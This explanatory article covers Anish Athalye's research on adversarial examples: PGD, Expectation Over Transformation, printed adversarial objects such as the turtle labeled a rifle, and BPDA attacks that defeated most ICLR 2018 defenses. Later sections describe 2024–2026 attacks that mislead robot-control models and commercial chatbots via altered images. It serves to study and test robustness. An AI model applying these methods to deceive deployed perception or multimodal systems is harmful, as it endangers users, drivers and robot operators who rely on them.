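# Anish Athalye's research on robust adversarial examples and obfuscated gradients

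## Adversarial examples and the two 2018 papers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The input is usually a photograph. A person still sees a cat in the altered version, but an image classifier (a program that labels pictures) outputs some other label, often with high confidence. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) compares these inputs to "optical illusions for machines". Researchers described this weakness in neural networks in 2013. By 2017 they were debating whether it mattered in the physical world, where cameras move and light changes, and whether any proposed defense removed it.

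Anish Athalye worked on both questions. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) addresses the first, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) addresses the second. The final versions of both papers appeared at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues.

Athalye finished a bachelor's and a master's degree at MIT in 2017. *Anish Athalye*, a career profile on The Org, lists a research internship at OpenAI for the same year. The doctorate that followed was in computer systems, and *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, 2024) dealt with proving that a system is secure from its specification down to its circuits. In 2021 Athalye co-founded Cleanlab, which makes software for finding errors in AI datasets. *Letter from the CEO* (Northcutt,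 2026) announced in January 2026 that the career network Handshake had bought the company. By November, *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) listed Athalye, a co-author, at Handshake AI Research.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Inception v3, a network that appears in both papers, takes an image of 299 by 299 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 268,203 numbers between 0 and 1. From these the network computes a score for each of 1,000 labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. The probability that the network gives to label y for image x is written P(y | x),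 and the label with the highest probability is the classification. Athalye and colleagues give Inception v3's accuracy on ordinary photographs as 78.0% for the top label, and 93.9% if the right answer only has to be among the top five.

Almost all of this arithmetic is differentiable, so for any label and any one of the image's 268,203 numbers, one can calculate how fast the label's probability would change as that number increased. The gradient with respect to the input is the list of these rates for all the numbers. Backpropagation computes it by applying the chain rule backwards through the network, from output to pixels.

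Engineers use the same algorithm to train networks, holding the images fixed and adjusting the network's weights (its internal parameters) until the right labels become probable. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image until a wrong label becomes probable. The attacks are so easy to carry out in large part because they need no special tools.

An invisible change can be enough because the attacker can change so many values at once. For a small change to the image, the change in log P is roughly the sum, over all the values, of each slope times the change in that value. If the attacker can change each value by at most ε, the best choice is to change every value by the full ε in the direction its slope favors. Log P then rises by about ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute sizes, which has 268,203 terms. Suppose the average slope has an absolute size of 0.001 (a made-up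 figure) and ε is 2/255, or about 0.0078. Log P then rises by about 2.1, which multiplies the label's probability by about eight, although each value changes by less than 1% of its range. In a real network the slopes change as the image changes, so the estimate holds only close to the starting image, and attackers therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

### How much the attacker may change

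"Slightly" needs a number, or any result could be dismissed as cheating. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated measure of distance. Two measures recur in this literature. For an original image x and an altered image x̂ they are:

- ℓ∞ distance: the largest change to any single value, max |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|
- ℓ2 distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

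An ℓ∞ bound limits how much the attacker can change each value in the image, but lets them change every value. An ℓ2 bound limits the overall size of the change, so the attacker can change some values a lot if they change others less. Athalye and colleagues report ℓ2 distortion as a root-mean-square value, which adjusts for the size of the image.

The ℓ∞ and root-mean-square distances can differ greatly. If an attacker changes one color value in one pixel from 0 to 1 and leaves the rest alone, the ℓ∞ distance is 1, the maximum possible, while the root-mean-square distance is only about 0.002. If the attacker instead shifts every value by 2/255, both distances are about 0.0078. A budget of 0.005 is therefore ambiguous unless the distance is specified.

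Both distances are stand-ins for whether two pictures look the same. At the budgets in these papers, pictures a small distance apart do look alike, but pictures can also look alike and be far apart. If a photograph is shifted one pixel to the left, nobody will notice, yet many of its values change by far more than any usual budget allows. A defense that holds within an ℓ∞ budget may therefore still fail against other changes a viewer would overlook.

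### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chooses. Targeted attacks are strictly harder, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one. They are also more informative on ImageNet, where many of the 1,000 labels are similar. Athalye and colleagues point out that calling a German shepherd a Doberman may not mean much, so their ImageNet attacks use randomly chosen target labels. For a defense, however, withstanding untargeted attacks is the stronger claim.

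The other half of a threat model is the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and the defense, but not the random values drawn at test time. If a defense rotates each incoming image by a random angle, for example, the attacker knows how likely each angle is but not which one will come up next. A black-box attacker doesn't have access to the model's internals, and either queries the model and studies its outputs or builds the example on a substitute model. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2017) notes that adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, which lets an attacker fool a network without knowing its parameters.

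A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can by ignoring the extra information, so white-box robustness is the more demanding claim. The creators of the defenses in the second paper claimed this kind of robustness. Almost any classifier will fail if the attacker can change the image without limit, so to test each defense fairly, Athalye and colleagues kept to the distance metric and perturbation limit that its creators had stated.

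### Projected gradient descent

With a target label ŷ and a budget ε, the attack becomes a constrained optimization problem: find the x̂ that makes log P(ŷ | x̂) as large as possible while the ℓ∞ distance between x and x̂ stays at or below ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to solve it. The attacker starts with x̂ equal to the original image and then repeats two lines:

1. x̂ ← x̂ + α · ∇ log P(ŷ | x̂)
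2. x̂ ← clip(x̂, x − ε, x + ε)

The first line moves the image a short way in the direction that makes the target more probable, and α sets the length of the step. The method is called "descent" because the step reduces the loss, −log P. The second line, the projection, moves any value that is more than ε from its original back to the edge of the allowed range. For example, if a value began at 0.500, ε is 0.0078, and a step takes it to 0.530, the projection sets it to 0.5078. A working program also clips every value to between 0 and 1 so that the result is a valid image.

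Other optimizers also work. For ℓ2 budgets, the second paper uses an earlier method by Carlini and Wagner, which includes the size of the change in the quantity being optimized. Athalye and colleagues consider the choice of optimizer far less important than using an iterative one, and they ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations.

### A cat that becomes guacamole

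In his July 2017 tutorial *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye runs the two lines on a photograph of a cat that Inception v3 classifies correctly. He arbitrarily picks "guacamole" as the target. He limits the change to ε = 2/255 in ℓ∞ distance, so no color value may move by more than two levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. He uses 100 steps with a step size α of 0.1.

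Every ten steps the program prints the loss, which here is −log P("guacamole"), with the natural logarithm. Taking exp(−loss) turns it back into a probability:

| Step | Loss | Probability of "guacamole" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.19 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.580 | 56.0% |
| 30 | 0.0322 | 96.8% |
| 50 | 0.0160 | 98.4% |
| 100 | 0.0089 | 99.1% |

A network that spread its probability evenly over 1,000 labels would give guacamole 0.1%, a loss of 6.9. By step 10 the loss is well below that, though the classification has not necessarily changed. By step 20 it must have changed, because guacamole has more than half the probability and no other label can have more. The remaining 80 steps mostly increase the network's confidence, and they do so slowly because the gradient of this loss shrinks as the target's probability nears 1, and because any pixel value that has reached the limit of its allowed change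 can't move further in that direction.

Athalye describes the finished picture of the cat as visually indistinguishable from the original, with no artifacts. The run used one image, one network and one target, so it doesn't give a success rate, but it shows that the attack requires only a short loop of code and a network whose weights anyone can download.

The picture also stopped working as an adversarial example when Athalye rotated it by 22.5 degrees. PGD had optimized it for only one view, and the two lines above don't account for any others.

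### The two papers

That fragility was the starting point of the first paper. In July 2017 Lu and three co-authors had argued that adversarial examples were no cause for worry in self-driving cars, whose cameras see each object from many distances and angles. *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017) responded on OpenAI's website within about a week, and a short paper by Athalye and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, followed the same month. Athalye and Sutskever reproduced the reported brittleness of ordinary adversarial examples under small transformations. They then asked whether all adversarial examples were this brittle, or only those that nobody had optimized to withstand a change of view. Athalye wrote the final version, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, with Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok instead of Sutskever. It extended the work from flat images to solid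 objects, including a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle from most viewpoints.

The second paper, first posted in February 2018, turned from attacks to defenses. Athalye and Nicholas Carlini, then at the University of California, Berkeley, contributed equally, and David Wagner, also at Berkeley, was the third author. Researchers routinely tested defenses against iterative attacks such as PGD, and a new group of defenses appeared to withstand them. But PGD can fail either because there is no adversarial example within the budget, in which case the defense works, or because the gradient no longer points towards the many that exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, another leading machine-learning conference, to see which reason explained their good results. They found that seven relied on misleading or unusable gradients. The paper won one of the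 two best paper awards at ICML 2018.

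## Making an adversarial object that works from many viewpoints

### The stop-sign dispute

In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial examples and photographed the pages, and a classifier still mislabeled the photos. But they photographed each page almost straight on, with QR codes around it so that software could crop and square up the picture. A camera on a moving car doesn't have these aids. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that as a car approaches a stop sign, a perturbation that works at one distance will fail at most others.

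To test this, they altered photographs of stop signs to defeat YOLO, a program that finds and labels the objects in a scene, then printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them again. From 0.5 meters, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered with an iterative method much like PGD. From 1.5 meters, the rates were nearly equal, at 28% and 27%. The team also attached altered signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windshield. YOLO labeled one of them a sports ball in two frames and labeled it correctly in the rest, so a car that took a majority vote over recent frames would have stopped.

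This was weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. At 1.5 meters YOLO missed most of the ordinary signs too, so there were few detections left for an attack to prevent. In a parallel test on a traffic-sign classifier, one attack got stronger with distance, cutting recognition to 70% of its normal rate at 0.5 meters and to 23% at 1.5 meters. Lu and colleagues reasonably concluded that each perturbation has some distance at which it works best, but they had optimized every perturbation for a single view. They ended by asking whether someone could construct an example that works under most viewing conditions.

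In his reply of July 17, Athalye gave an example even more fragile than the stop signs. Inception v3 labeled an altered cat "desktop computer", but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". On an image 299 pixels wide, that adds about 0.6 of a pixel to the width. He then showed altered cats that kept their false label at every scale he had targeted, and others that also kept that label under random rotation, shifts and noise.

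In December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) fooled both YOLO and a second detector, Faster R-CNN, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They also made adversarial physical objects, though these needed large perturbations. The results answered a question the three had raised with a fourth author when they saw no need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection.

### Expectation Over Transformation

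Athalye's method, Expectation Over Transformation (EOT), puts a random transformation t between the picture and the classifier and optimizes the average result. The attacker first chooses a distribution T of transformations, such as all rotations of up to 45 degrees either way, and then solves:

maximize E[log P(ŷ | t(x̂))] over t drawn from T, with ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

E stands for the expected value, which is the average over T. There are infinitely many rotations, so nobody can compute this average by trying them all. But PGD only needs the gradient of the average, and the attacker can estimate that by sampling. Written out, the average is a sum (strictly, an integral) of terms p(t) · log P(ŷ | t(x̂)), where p(t) is the probability of drawing t. Changing the picture doesn't change p(t), so differentiation leaves p(t) in place as a weight:

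∇ E[log P(ŷ | t(x̂))] = E[∇ log P(ŷ | t(x̂))]

The right-hand side is an average of ordinary gradients, one for each transformation. At each step the attacker draws a few transformations at random, backpropagates through each, and averages the resulting gradients. This estimate is noisy but correct on average, and because every step uses fresh draws, the errors tend to cancel over hundreds of steps. The transformations have to be differentiable so that the attacker can backpropagate through them.

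The logarithm also makes the loss fall far more when the optimizer fixes a failed view than when it improves a good one. A view in which the target has a probability of 0.1% adds 6.9 to the loss, while raising the probability in another view from 90% to 99% lowers the loss by less than 0.1.

### A cat that stays guacamole when it turns

In the tutorial, Athalye applies this method to the cat picture that had lost its "guacamole" label when rotated 22.5 degrees. Each step draws 10 random angles between −45 and +45 degrees, rotates the picture by each, and averages the 10 losses. He lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255 and takes 300 steps, so the network processes 3,000 rotated pictures, compared with 100 pictures for the single-view attack.

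The average loss falls from 0.080 at step 50 to 0.0023 at step 300. The 10 losses at step 300 add up to about 0.023 and none can be negative, so guacamole had a probability of at least 97.7% at each of those 10 angles. The loss doesn't fall steadily. It rises from 0.0035 at step 200 to 0.0066 at step 250, which is unsurprising when every step uses different angles. The finished picture is still classified as "guacamole" at 22.5 degrees.

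The new picture had four times the perturbation budget of the old one, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two methods. Athalye and Sutskever ran a fairer comparison, giving three methods the same budget (ε = 0.05) and the same task of getting a cat classified as "oil filter" at every zoom level from 1x to 5x. Plain PGD succeeded only at 1x. PGD against a fixed set of five zoom levels succeeded at those five but failed in between, which shows that an attacker can overfit to a short list of views. EOT, which drew its zoom levels at random from the whole range, succeeded throughout.

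### From pictures to solid objects

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues then moved to three dimensions. They changed an object's texture, the flat picture that wraps around its surface, but not its shape. The classifier receives an image of the object rather than the texture itself, so the transformation t now has to include every step that turns the texture into that image.

Rendering a solid object involves perspective and hidden surfaces, but it is simple to differentiate with respect to the texture once the pose is fixed. Each pixel is then either background or a weighted mix of a few points on the texture, so the whole view is Mx + b, where x is the texture written as a list of numbers, M is a matrix of weights, and b is the background. If a pixel shows 70% of one texture point and 30% of its neighbor, its row in M holds 0.7, 0.3 and zeros. Backpropagation multiplies by M transposed, which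 passes 0.7 of the pixel's gradient to the first point and 0.3 to the neighbor. Points on the far side of the object get no gradient from that view, so they depend on other randomly drawn poses. The program computes a new M and b for every pose.

The distance measure had to change too. A limit on the texture would treat a change on the underside like a change on the face, although viewers may rarely see the underside. The final version of the method therefore compares the views, after the transformation:

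maximize E[log P(ŷ | t(x̂))] − λ · E[‖LAB(t(x̂)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂]

LAB represents colors as numbers so that equal distances correspond roughly to equal differences for the human eye. With red-green-blue values, the same numerical shift can be obvious in one color and hard to notice in another. The weight λ sets how much reliability the attacker will give up to make the change less noticeable. Unlike ε, λ penalizes the change without limiting its size, so the attacker learns only afterwards how large the change is.

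For objects that they meant to print, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues also had to allow for lighting, camera noise and printing errors. They added all of these to T. With colors on a scale from 0 to 1, they drew each value uniformly from these ranges:

| What varies | Flat images | Printed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | ±22.5° | any |
| Size or distance | scale 0.9 to 1.4 | camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
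| Brightness, added | ±0.05 | ±0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | none | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Each color channel, added | none | ±0.15 |
| Each color channel, multiplied | none | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

The brightness ranges model lighting, and the noise models the camera's sensor. The separate ranges for red, green and blue model the printer's color errors, which were large even though the printer was among the best on the market. An earlier attack on face recognition, which used printed eyeglass frames, handled such errors with a map of the colors that the printer could reproduce. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues instead made the texture work despite any color error within the range. This method also works when the error differs from one print to the next, but it requires a larger perturbation. They expected that a better printer or a more detailed model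 of it would have allowed a subtler texture.

### How often the objects worked

Athalye and his colleagues measured adversariality, the share of sampled views that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The mean was 96.4% for 1,000 flat images and 83.4% for 200 simulated objects, each sampled from 100 random views. Adversariality varied widely between the simulated objects.

They then printed two objects, a turtle with "rifle" as its target and a baseball with "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each:

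| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

When the classifier didn't choose the target label, it often chose a related one. After "rifle", its most common label for the turtle was "revolver", followed by "holster", and it often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". The textures had evidently made related labels more likely too, and the classifier rarely identified the original object even when it missed the target.

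These percentages come from 200 photographs of two objects. The photographer walked around each object and moved it up and down, and the team explicitly declined to call the resulting viewpoints random. The turtle's 82% is therefore not an estimate of how often a photo from a random position would be classified as "rifle". The simulated figure does come from random views, but it doesn't account for errors in the simulation. The turtle and baseball results also differ too much to predict the result for a third object.

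### Is it a practical concern?

The experiments by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues show that an attacker who has a classifier's weights can print an object that the classifier will mislabel under conditions chosen in advance. This is narrower than their conclusion that adversarial objects "are a practical concern for real world systems". They attacked only Inception v3, and some of the changes to the objects were easy to see. A wider range of viewing conditions generally requires a larger perturbation, and solid objects require a larger one than flat images. EOT doesn't guarantee that an object will work outside the chosen range, although the turtle did keep its adversarial label under very different lighting.

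Later experiments confirm that the distribution matters a great deal. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) rebuilt real scenes as 3D models and moved a virtual camera around adversarial patches, printed patterns that an attacker sticks on an object. A patch that worked from its original viewpoint often failed outside a narrow range of distances and angles, and EOT with realistic geometry widened that range. Warping a flat picture of the patch was a poor substitute because it predicted high success for close, slanting views in which the physical patch almost never worked.

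Solid adversarial objects work better than flat patches when viewed at a slant. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, used EOT to texture objects that draw a robot arm away from its goal. In simulation, a flat patch drew the arm to itself in 73% of trials when the camera faced it nearly straight on, but in only 15% at angles of 60 to 70 degrees. The textured object did so in 78% and 40% of trials. On a real robot, the printed objects succeeded in 50% to 73% of trials, depending on the object and scene, and in 33% to 37% under constantly changing light. The team had full access to the small network that steered the arm.

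The same approach works on larger and newer models than the 2015-era classifier that the turtle fooled. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tex3D*, attacked models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulation, their textures raised the average failure rate of one such model, π0.5, from 2.8% to 69.3%. With a real robot arm and 3D-printed objects, tasks failed about 67% of the time, compared with 50% to 57% for flat patches that also used EOT. The attack was much weaker without access to the target's weights. Textures made for another model, OpenVLA, caused π0.5 to fail in 28% to 37% of simulated tasks.

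Attackers can now often fool a model with an altered image file without access to the model's weights. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain PGD against public image models and sent the results to commercial chatbots. Like EOT, their method included differentiable transformations in the optimization, but the purpose was to make the image work on an unknown model. With a budget of 8/255, they altered photographs of ten public figures to resemble one another. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases and named the attacker's choice in 22% to 54%. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on five newer models (three versions of GPT-5.6,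 Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash). These results are strong evidence against the objection that attackers need white-box access, but they concern files that the attacker edits directly, without the effects of printing, lighting or camera angle.

The closest test of the original dispute used real cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used public models to build patches meant to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the papers that introduced the attacks.

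Part of the explanation is that once a car has detected a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past, so a hiding attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. The classifier got the baseball wrong in 90% of photographs, but even with an object as effective as the baseball, ten independent attempts at detection would all fail only about 35% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher because successive frames resemble each other. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to report a sign that isn't there, since one success is enough. The majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed in 2017 would protect a car better against that attack.

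## Attacking a defense whose gradients mislead

Before 2018, researchers used the term "gradient masking" to describe models that lack useful gradients even though adversarial examples exist. Some models develop gradient masking during training, for example by learning gradients that point the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues introduced the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defense's design, whether or not the designers intended it.

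"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" identifies three causes of misleading gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, often because some step in the defense isn't differentiable. Stochastic gradients depend on random choices the defense makes at test time, so a gradient computed for one draw can mislead the attacker about the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

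### Shattered gradients and BPDA

Many defenses clean up an image before classifying it. If g is the cleaning step and f is the classifier, the defended model computes f(g(x)). By the chain rule, its gradient is the gradient of f at the cleaned image, multiplied by the slope of g. If g rounds colors to a few levels, its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the product is zero too and PGD stays at its starting point.

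Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the defense unchanged in the forward direction, but replaces g with a smooth stand-in during backpropagation. A cleaning step should barely alter an ordinary image, so g(x) ≈ x, and the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input and has a slope of 1. This gives:

∇f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇f(x) at g(x̂)

The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and uses that gradient to change the uncleaned image.

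Suppose a defense takes a single number instead of an image and rounds it to the nearest 0.25. The attacker wants to raise the score u², where u is the rounded value. The input x = 0.30 rounds to 0.25, for a score of 0.0625. A slightly larger or smaller x also rounds to 0.25, so the true gradient is 0. With BPDA, the attacker ignores the rounding when computing the gradient and uses the slope of u² at u = 0.25, which is 0.5. With a step size of 0.2, x moves to 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40. That rounds to 0.5, and the score rises to 0.25.

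Smaller steps would work too. With a step size of 0.1, the first step only reaches 0.35, which still rounds to 0.25, but the attacker continues from 0.35 and reaches 0.40 on the second step. The true slope is zero at almost every point, but a slope of 1 is right on average because the output rises by 0.25 for every 0.25 of input.

The stand-in doesn't have to be the identity function, and it can replace any layer of the network. The attacker should use it only in the backward pass. Using it in both passes means attacking a different model, and Athalye and colleagues found this many times less effective against one defense and completely ineffective against another. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an ordinary attack because each step is slightly inaccurate.

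### Thermometer encoding

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) proposed a defense that turns each color value into a row of zeros and ones. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had earlier argued that adversarial examples exist because networks behave almost linearly, which lets many tiny changes add up. The encoding was meant to break this linearity. With l levels, entry k is 1 if the color value exceeds k/l and 0 otherwise. With 10 levels, 0.66 passes the first six thresholds (0.1 to 0.6) and becomes 1111110000.

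Each entry jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is useless. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced entry k with:

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For a pixel value of 0.66, the ten entries become 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. The first six now have a slope of 1, so backpropagation can carry the network's gradient through them to the pixel.

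The paper wrongly states that rounding these values down (the "floor" function) recovers the original encoding. The values are all below 1, so rounding down gives ten zeros. Rounding up (the "ceiling" function) gives the correct encoding, 1111110000. The error doesn't affect the attack, which uses only the slopes of the stand-in.

Buckman and colleagues had tested their defense with an attack designed for the encoded values. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs in ten classes, they reported 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031 without adversarial training. BPDA reduced accuracy to 0% at the same ε, and to 1% at about half that ε.

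They had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, using examples from their own attack, and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure against the original attack, then cut it to 30% with BPDA. Adversarial training alone did better, at 47%. Athalye and colleagues attribute the combination's lower accuracy to the weak attack used in training, which left the model unprepared for a stronger one.

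### Stochastic gradients and EOT

EOT, which Athalye had developed to cope with changing camera angles, works just as well when the defense itself transforms the image at random.

Xie and four co-authors proposed a defense that randomly resizes each image to between 299 and 330 pixels wide, then randomly pads it with zeros to 331. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The designers tested the defense with an attack optimized against a small fixed set of these combinations, and Inception v3 still classified 32.8% of the images correctly. They considered an attack on many more combinations "computationally impossible". But EOT needs only a small random sample at each step. It reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

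Attacking some defenses requires both techniques. Guo and three co-authors tested five ways of transforming an image, including quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. Quilting is random and non-differentiable, so Athalye and colleagues used EOT to average over the randomness and BPDA to approximate the gradient. Guo's team had reported over 60% accuracy for their strongest defenses and called the attacker's ignorance of the random values "particularly crucial". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% without knowing those values.

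The result for a third random defense, Stochastic Activation Pruning (SAP), rested on a mistake. SAP makes r random draws from the neurons in each layer, favoring those with large outputs, and sets any neuron it doesn't draw to zero. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over 10 random runs at each step and reported that the defended model's accuracy fell to 0%. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) showed in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the attack had beaten a weakened copy of the defense.

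SAP averages the outputs of many runs, but Carlini's copy left this step out. To keep its accuracy on ordinary images at about 83%, the copy needed twice as many draws as the designers prescribed. A neuron survives with probability 1 − (1 − p)^r, where p is the chance of picking it on a single draw and r is the number of draws. For a neuron of average size in a wide layer, this is about 63% with the prescribed number of draws and 86% with twice as many, so the copy dropped far fewer neurons.

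The 2018 attack reached its target less than half the time against the correct version of SAP, even with over 10,000 steps. Dhillon, who had designed SAP, and Carlini then tried BPDA, keeping the random pruning in the forward pass and leaving it out of the backward pass. This reduced accuracy to 0.1%, so the original conclusion about SAP was right even though the evidence for it was wrong. They warned that attackers have to use BPDA carefully because it applies an incorrect gradient, which often makes an attack worse.

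### Vanishing gradients and reparameterization

Backpropagation through a long chain of steps multiplies their slopes together. A hundred slopes of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred slopes of 1.1 multiply to almost 14,000. A defense that runs a neural network many times before classifying an image can therefore have gradients that are mathematically correct but too small or too large to use.

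Song, Nowozin and colleagues proposed a defense of this kind in *PixelDefend* (2017). They had found that PixelCNN, a network trained to estimate how likely an image is, assigns low probabilities to adversarial images. PixelDefend changes an image's color values one at a time, setting each to the most probable value within a small range. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and each choice depends on those before it. For an ordinary classifier protected this way, Song and colleagues claimed 46% accuracy at ε = 0.031. They dismissed an attack on the whole system because of the computation required and vanishing gradients. Athalye and colleagues avoided both problems by treating PixelDefend as the identity function in the backward pass, and their attack reduced accuracy to 9%.

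Defense-GAN uses a similar idea with a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. Given an image x, the defense uses gradient descent to search for the z that makes G(z) most similar to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. The generator was trained to produce ordinary handwritten digits, so the defense's designers hoped that the adversarial change would not appear in G(z).

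Reparameterization gets around this search. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), choosing a differentiable function h whose outputs the cleaning step leaves alone, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The defended model f(g(h(z))) then equals f(h(z)), and the attacker no longer has to differentiate through g. For Defense-GAN, the obvious choice of h is the generator itself, because the closest match to an image it can draw is that same image. The attacker then looks for the z that minimizes:

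‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the new image close to the original. The second, weighted by c, is an attack loss that falls as the classifier moves towards a mistake. In an early version of their paper, Athalye and colleagues report that this attack always succeeded against an idealized Defense-GAN with a perfect search, so the generator could evidently produce adversarial digits. The attack needed changes about 1.5 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

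The attack failed against the real Defense-GAN because the defense's search is imperfect and often settled on a slightly different image, which the classifier labeled correctly. Athalye and colleagues went back to BPDA, which lowered accuracy from a claimed 96% to 55%. Carlini presented the defense as an open challenge in their ICML talk.

A 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) answered the challenge. Jalal and colleagues also searched over z, but they added random noise to G(z) and optimized the average result, as in EOT. This makes the attack depend less on exactly where the defense's search ends. Defense-GAN's accuracy fell to 3% under the same budget, and to 5% with the settings its designers had recommended.

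### The nine defenses

The case study covered nine ICLR 2018 papers that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. This table gives the 2018 results for each defense without added adversarial training:

| Defense | Idea | Cause of obfuscation | Attack | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turn colors into rows of zeros and ones | Shattered | BPDA | 0% |
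| Input transformations | Crop, compress or rebuild the image | Shattered, some also stochastic | BPDA, EOT or both | 0% |
| LID detector | Flag images with unusual neighbors | Shattered | High-confidence examples | 5% |
| SAP | Drop neurons at random | Stochastic | EOT (BPDA in the 2020 correction) | 0% (0.1% when corrected) |
| Random resizing and padding | Vary the image's size and position | Stochastic | EOT | 0% |
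| PixelDefend | Make the image more probable | Vanishing | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replace the image with a generated one | Vanishing or exploding | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Train on adversarial examples | None found | Iterative attacks | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also train on another model's adversarial examples | None found | Iterative attacks | 15% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the defenses, because the tests used different datasets and budgets. Random resizing and the input transformations were tested on ImageNet, Defense-GAN on the much easier MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, and the other six on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.031 in six cases and 0.015 for cascade training.

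The two ℓ2 budgets are harder to interpret because the paper's summary table lists 0.005 for both the input transformations and Defense-GAN, but in different units. For Defense-GAN, the figure is the ℓ2 distance divided by the 784 pixels, which allows a root-mean-square change of about 0.14 per pixel. For the input transformations, 0.005 appears to be the root-mean-square change itself. The text gives 0.05 instead, but that can't be right if the change was 1% of the size of the image, as the text also states.

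Adversarial training, in the form proposed by Madry and four co-authors, was the main success. It chooses the network's weights θ to solve:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here y is the correct label and ℓ is the loss. For each training image, PGD searches for the change δ that most increases the current network's loss, and the training step then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. This process does not hide the gradient from a later attacker. Athalye and colleagues still fooled the network on 53% of test images, which was consistent with what Madry's team had claimed. They also noted that earlier researchers had found the method hard to scale to ImageNet, and that training against ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection under other distance measures.

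Cascade adversarial training also held up, but its designers had claimed much less robustness for it. They trained one model, then added adversarial examples made for that model to the training data of a second. They had already tested the defense with a strong iterative attack and reported about 16% accuracy at ε = 0.015. Standard adversarial training kept over 70% at the same ε.

The LID detector failed in a different way from the others. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how the distances from an input to its nearest neighbors grow, measured inside the network. Ma and colleagues had found that LID was higher for adversarial examples. They tried to fool their own detector by adding LID to the attacker's loss, but never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues explain that the gradient accounts only for the current nearest neighbors, which may change as the image does.

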